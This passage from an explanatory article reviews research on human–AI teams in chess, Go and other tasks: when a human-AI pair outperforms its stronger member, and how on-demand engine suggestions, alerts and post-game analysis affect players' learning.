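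A stronger AI is much harder for the pair to outplay. Suppose the AI is right in 95 positions and the player in 60, and only the player is right in two. Only the AI is then right in 37, so the player has to be more than 18.5 times as likely to overrule the AI when only the player is right as when only the AI is right. The player would therefore have to overrule the AI very rarely.

In chess, one correction that saves a lost game can make up for several slightly inferior moves. In the unequal teams, the oracle rarely chose Maia's moves, which suggests that the weaker partner helped through a few important decisions. Such decisions are hard for a manager to learn to recognise because there are so few examples.

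### What over 100 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues examined how often pairs meet these conditions in practice. Their meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

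| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better member alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was the better member | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was the better member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

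People usually did better with AI help, but the pair usually did worse than its stronger member. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average difference of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular pair will do. Quiz teams, for example, did better than both their human players and their AI agents.

The relative strength of the person and the AI made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Their score alone was barely better than guessing between fake and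 genuine, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

Better judgement could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency for people to favour their own answers. Suppose a person adopts 60% of the AI's good corrections and gives up 10% of their own right answers for its wrong ones. If only the human is right in 30 cases out of 100 and only the AI is right in 10, the pair gains six right answers and loses three, for a synergy of +3. If those case counts are swapped, the person saves nine answers that the AI would have got wrong but refuses 12 good corrections, for a synergy of −3. The person is equally discerning in both cases, but favouring their own answers does more harm when the AI is the stronger partner.

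The type of task also mattered. Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, led to losses on average. Creation tasks, such as writing text, showed an average gain, which was not significant and rested on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Choosing a chess move is a decision task. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made a complete decision, and the human then made the final one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving each partner only the parts it does better, but just three of the experiments assigned separate parts in advance. The average result in those three was positive (+0.22) but far from significant.

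Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiments and found that explanations may help when people also learn the right answer after each decision. Average synergy was −0.31 when people received explanations without this feedback and +0.30 when they received both, although the latter's range of plausible values included zero.

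This evidence is tentative because only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback on outcomes, and none compared people who received it with people who did not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback also helps only if people can learn from it. In three experiments with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

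## What suggestions do to the player's own skill

Synergy and augmentation compare results while the AI is helping. But most chess tournaments ban engines, so a player who trains with suggestions eventually has to play without them. Results then depend on what the player learned during training.

### Three effects of help

Suggestions can improve a player's results while they are available, leave the player more skilled than before, or leave the player less skilled than if they had practised alone. All three can be true of the same player. In an invented example, two groups of equally good beginners play the same number of training games and take a test without help before and after the training.

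| | Test before training | Average score during training | Test after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with suggestions | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Trained without suggestions | 40 | 50 | 60 |

During training, players with suggestions score 25 points more than those without. Their own test scores rise by 15 points, so they also become better players. But they finish five points below the group that practised alone, so the suggestions reduced how much they learned.

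The players could never score 75 by themselves, so their fall from 75 to 55 when the suggestions stop is not a loss of skill. The plateau in Connect Four also doesn't show what players learned from a highly trained agent, because they never had to play without it. To find out whether help harms learning, researchers need a comparison group that practises just as much without help, and they need to test everyone without it.

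### Help on demand in chess clubs

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed chess learners for 12 weeks in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer's summary, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Participants received $10 and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

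Participants played training games on an app against an engine matched to their level, alongside their usual lessons with a coach. At critical moments, the app alerted them that the position contained an optimal move, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed they had found the move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered.

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis describes how the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version of the app with an extra button, which revealed the best move, the idea behind that move and a suggested continuation. Everything else was the same, including the alerts and the payments, so both groups had AI help but only one could ask for more.

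In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that participants who had only the alerts improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, while those who also had the button improved by 30%. The researchers tested both groups without AI assistance. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the difference remained in follow-up tests weeks later. The percentages allow a clear comparison between the groups, but they are a poor guide to how strong the participants became, because Poulidis does not convert them into Elo points or give the underlying scores in either account.

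In the training games, by contrast, participants with the button played better at first, as expected with the best move available on request. A coach who looked only at those early games would have concluded that the button was working. The other participants had to find every move themselves, but they improved steadily and eventually caught up.

The button reduced learning, but it apparently did not leave its users worse off than if they had never used the app. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than students who had no access to the app. That comparison is weaker than the one between the two versions of the app, because the researchers did not randomly assign those students to go without it, and they may have been less motivated. It also combines the effects of AI help and 12 weeks of extra practice.

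No group used the app without AI tips, so the experiment cannot show whether the alerts improved learning, or whether participants with the button would have learned more by playing the same games alone.

### Why requests kept growing

Participants with the button used it to get the answer about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last, or once every three or four moves. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of the group picked training with no tips, more than chose any other option.

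Poulidis calls this an agency trap, in which players repeatedly choose the convenience of an answer now over the benefit of learning later. The app may have made the trap worse. Its leaderboard ranked participants partly on performance, which rewarded good moves even if participants learned nothing from them. The engine also adapted to each player's level. If it became stronger as a participant's assisted results improved, the games would have become too hard to play alone, and participants would have asked for more suggestions for that reason too.

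Participants with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made them feel less accomplished. Less practice can explain only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so participants must also have learned less from each game.

The loss came mainly from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the participant's ability. Asking in trivial or hopelessly complicated positions made little difference, as expected if people learn by working out moves they can only just find. But participants chose when to ask, and those who asked in manageable positions may have been less patient learners in other ways.

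Advanced players overused the button as beginners did, so chess skill offered no protection. Motivation helped more, since participants who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment lost much less learning to the button, but even they did better without it.

Poulidis and the Bastanis treat those hours as a sign of motivation, but the hours may also reflect practice outside the app. Someone who plays ten hours of ordinary chess a week still works out many positions alone, so the button can do less harm to their skill, whatever their self-control.

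Knowledge at Wharton's article lists possible remedies, including a 30-second wait before each hint and a limit on requests per session. The limit resembles the intervention budget in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The chess-club experiment compared unlimited requests with none, so it does not show how many requests a learner could make without losing much.

### Sixteen minutes of live suggestions

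*Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) included a group that practised without any AI, which the chess-club experiment lacked. The game has up to nine targets on the screen and is similar to the target chase that Mayer and colleagues later used to compare AI partners, but here the AI only advises.

The AI plans several interceptions ahead but marks only the next place to click, updating its advice as the player moves. In pilot studies, people found the suggestions erratic because the AI kept switching routes. The researchers therefore made it keep a plan until it found one at least 20% better.

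The 189 participants played two blocks of eight minutes, with help in one block, both or neither.

| Group | First block | Second block | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never helped | No suggestions | No suggestions | 48 |
| Helped first | Suggestions | No suggestions | 48 |
| Helped later | No suggestions | Suggestions | 45 |
| Always helped | Suggestions | Suggestions | 48 |

The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of what the AI achieved alone in an identical game. People who always had suggestions scored about 10 percentage points higher than people who never had them (p = 0.008). The group that started with suggestions scored lower after losing them (p = 0.024).

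The relevant test of learning compares that group with the never-helped group in the second block, when both played without suggestions. Their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.522). The group that had lost its help also tended to do better than the never-helped group had done in its first block, as complete beginners (p = 0.062). Karny and colleagues conclude that the AI was neither an effective teacher nor a crutch. The t-values they report for these two comparisons do not match the p-values, so the p-values are only a rough guide.

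The second block showed no significant difference, but the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect one. The immediate 10-point benefit of constant help had a t-value of 3.25, which implies a standard error of about three points. If the comparison in the second block was about as precise, its margin of error was roughly six points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a lasting gain or loss more than half as large as the immediate benefit.

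The game also gave people little time to become dependent on help and little skill to lose. Players who never had suggestions had stopped improving significantly by the third of the four rounds. Nobody came back another day, so the study could not have shown an effect that takes weeks to build up, as the requests in the chess clubs did.

### Whether perceptual games are different

Karny and colleagues suggest that the AI did little harm to players' own skill because the game depends on quick perceptual decisions, which give people less reason to let the AI think for them. They expect more over-reliance in strategic games, where an assistant lets people skip demanding steps.

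Their results support this to some extent. Participants rated the game about equally demanding with and without suggestions. If the AI had been doing their thinking, they should have found the game easier with suggestions. They also still had to watch the targets and click in the right place themselves, and their clicks landed an average of 60 to 80 pixels from the suggested spot, in an area 800 pixels wide.

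But the game requires planning as well as perception. Players have to decide which target to chase now so that they can reach others later, and some complained that the AI overlooked good routes through clusters of targets. The suggestions may instead have taught little because they showed only the next click and left players to guess the rest of the plan. The unhelpful tip about plating in the kitchen game had a similar weakness.

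Experiments outside games offer a partial test, since they used tasks that an AI could complete entirely. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran two trials with fractions and one with reading comprehension. One group had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. The other group worked without AI throughout. Each session took about 15 minutes, similar in length to the interception game.

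| Trial | Last problems solved after AI help | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences are significant except the skip rate in the second trial. The first trial exaggerates the harm because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That rule removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those who could get answers from it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second trial corrected this by testing everyone before the AI appeared.

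Participants earned the same amount no matter how many problems they solved. A comment under Glessmer's post points out that people who had just got used to instant answers had little reason to work hard when the answers disappeared. Participants may therefore have skipped some problems because extra effort made little sense in a short paid task, rather than because they had become less persistent in general.

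These trials are consistent with Karny and colleagues' explanation but do not confirm it. A quarter of an hour was enough to harm performance when people could hand over the whole task, but the interception experiment was also much smaller and could have missed a similar effect. The second fractions trial found a difference of 0.2 standard deviations among 585 people. An experiment with 48 people in each group would detect a difference of that size only about one time in six. A better test would keep the suggestions the same and vary how much planning the game requires.

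The type of help also seems to matter more than its presence. In the second fractions trial, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A school mathematics experiment avoided this problem because researchers assigned the kind of help students got. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

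### Revealing the move or flagging the moment

The chess-club app alerted players when to think hard and had a button that showed them what to play. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They call a revealed move an action signal and an alert without a move an attention signal. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games of chess. They received action signals at critical moments in some games, attention signals at such moments in others, and no help in the rest.

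Action signals improved the immediate move most, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on the following moves. Overall, both kinds of signal were better than no help.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after an action signal the "uncharted waters" effect, and suggest that revealed moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant as saying, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

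Play may also get worse because the engine's move leads to a position that weaker players don't know how to handle, as in the value-aware experiments. Researchers could separate this cause from lower effort by looking at revealed moves that the player would have chosen anyway. If play still got worse after those moves, lower effort would be the more likely cause. But researchers would have to ask players for a first choice before showing the signal, and that question would itself make players think.

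Attention signals gave strong players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players benefited less and often needed more explicit help. A beginner may know that a position is critical and still not know what to look for. The chess-club app addressed this by explaining the missed move afterwards, so beginners had to try first but still got an answer.

Training with alerts may also leave players worse at recognising critical positions on their own, an effect neither chess experiment measured. Players need this skill in tournaments, where nobody points such positions out, and they get less practice at it if they always train with alerts. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these players with others who trained without alerts.

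The two-signal experiment measured performance within games, so it does not show how either kind of help affects skill over weeks or months. But it suggests a possible cause of the loss of skill in the chess clubs. If players think less after each revealed move, and reveal a move every three or four turns, they will spend much of a training game thinking less than they could.

### Learning from programs outside the game

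Players can also learn from a chess program without receiving suggestions during play. The earliest way was to play against it. Yao reports that in a 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 Elo points a year. One year's gain is small, since under the Elo formula 11 points raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

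Gaessler and Piezunka could not assign computers to players at random, so they looked for signs that the computers had caused the improvement. Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, reports that a technical limitation made early chess computers better training opponents for people playing White, and that players improved more with the white pieces than with the black. The benefit was also limited to players weaker than the computers available at the time. Someone who simply became keener on chess would have had no reason to improve in this pattern.

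Players who face a computer opponent still practise finding every move themselves. Analysing a finished game with an engine does not take away that practice either, but players have to choose which games to analyse. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on a large online chess platform. They report that feedback on failures improved later performance and feedback on successes reduced it, yet players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

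Analysing a lost game can show a player the mistake that lost it, while a player who analyses a win may be doing so mainly for enjoyment. It is less clear why analysing a win would make anyone play worse. Players may review their wins most during lucky streaks, after which their results would have fallen even without the analysis. The later version of the study, *Who Benefits from AI?*, presents online chess as a good setting for examining this kind of self-selection.

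Very strong players can learn from programs too. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the ideas of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They then studied the program's moves and tried more puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
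| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but there were few players and puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and there was no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets without studying the moves in between. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the results show that the grandmasters became better at predicting its choices, which may or may not help them win more games.

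Professional Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Programs overtook the best humans in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice.

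Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Professionals play their official games without a program, so this improvement is in their own play. But superhuman programs became available to the whole profession within a few years, so there is no similar group of professionals without them to compare against, and other changes in training during those years could have contributed. The measure also gives higher scores to moves a program would choose. A professional who memorises an opening from one program will score well when another program evaluates the moves, even without understanding them, so some of the improvement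 may come from memory rather than better judgement.
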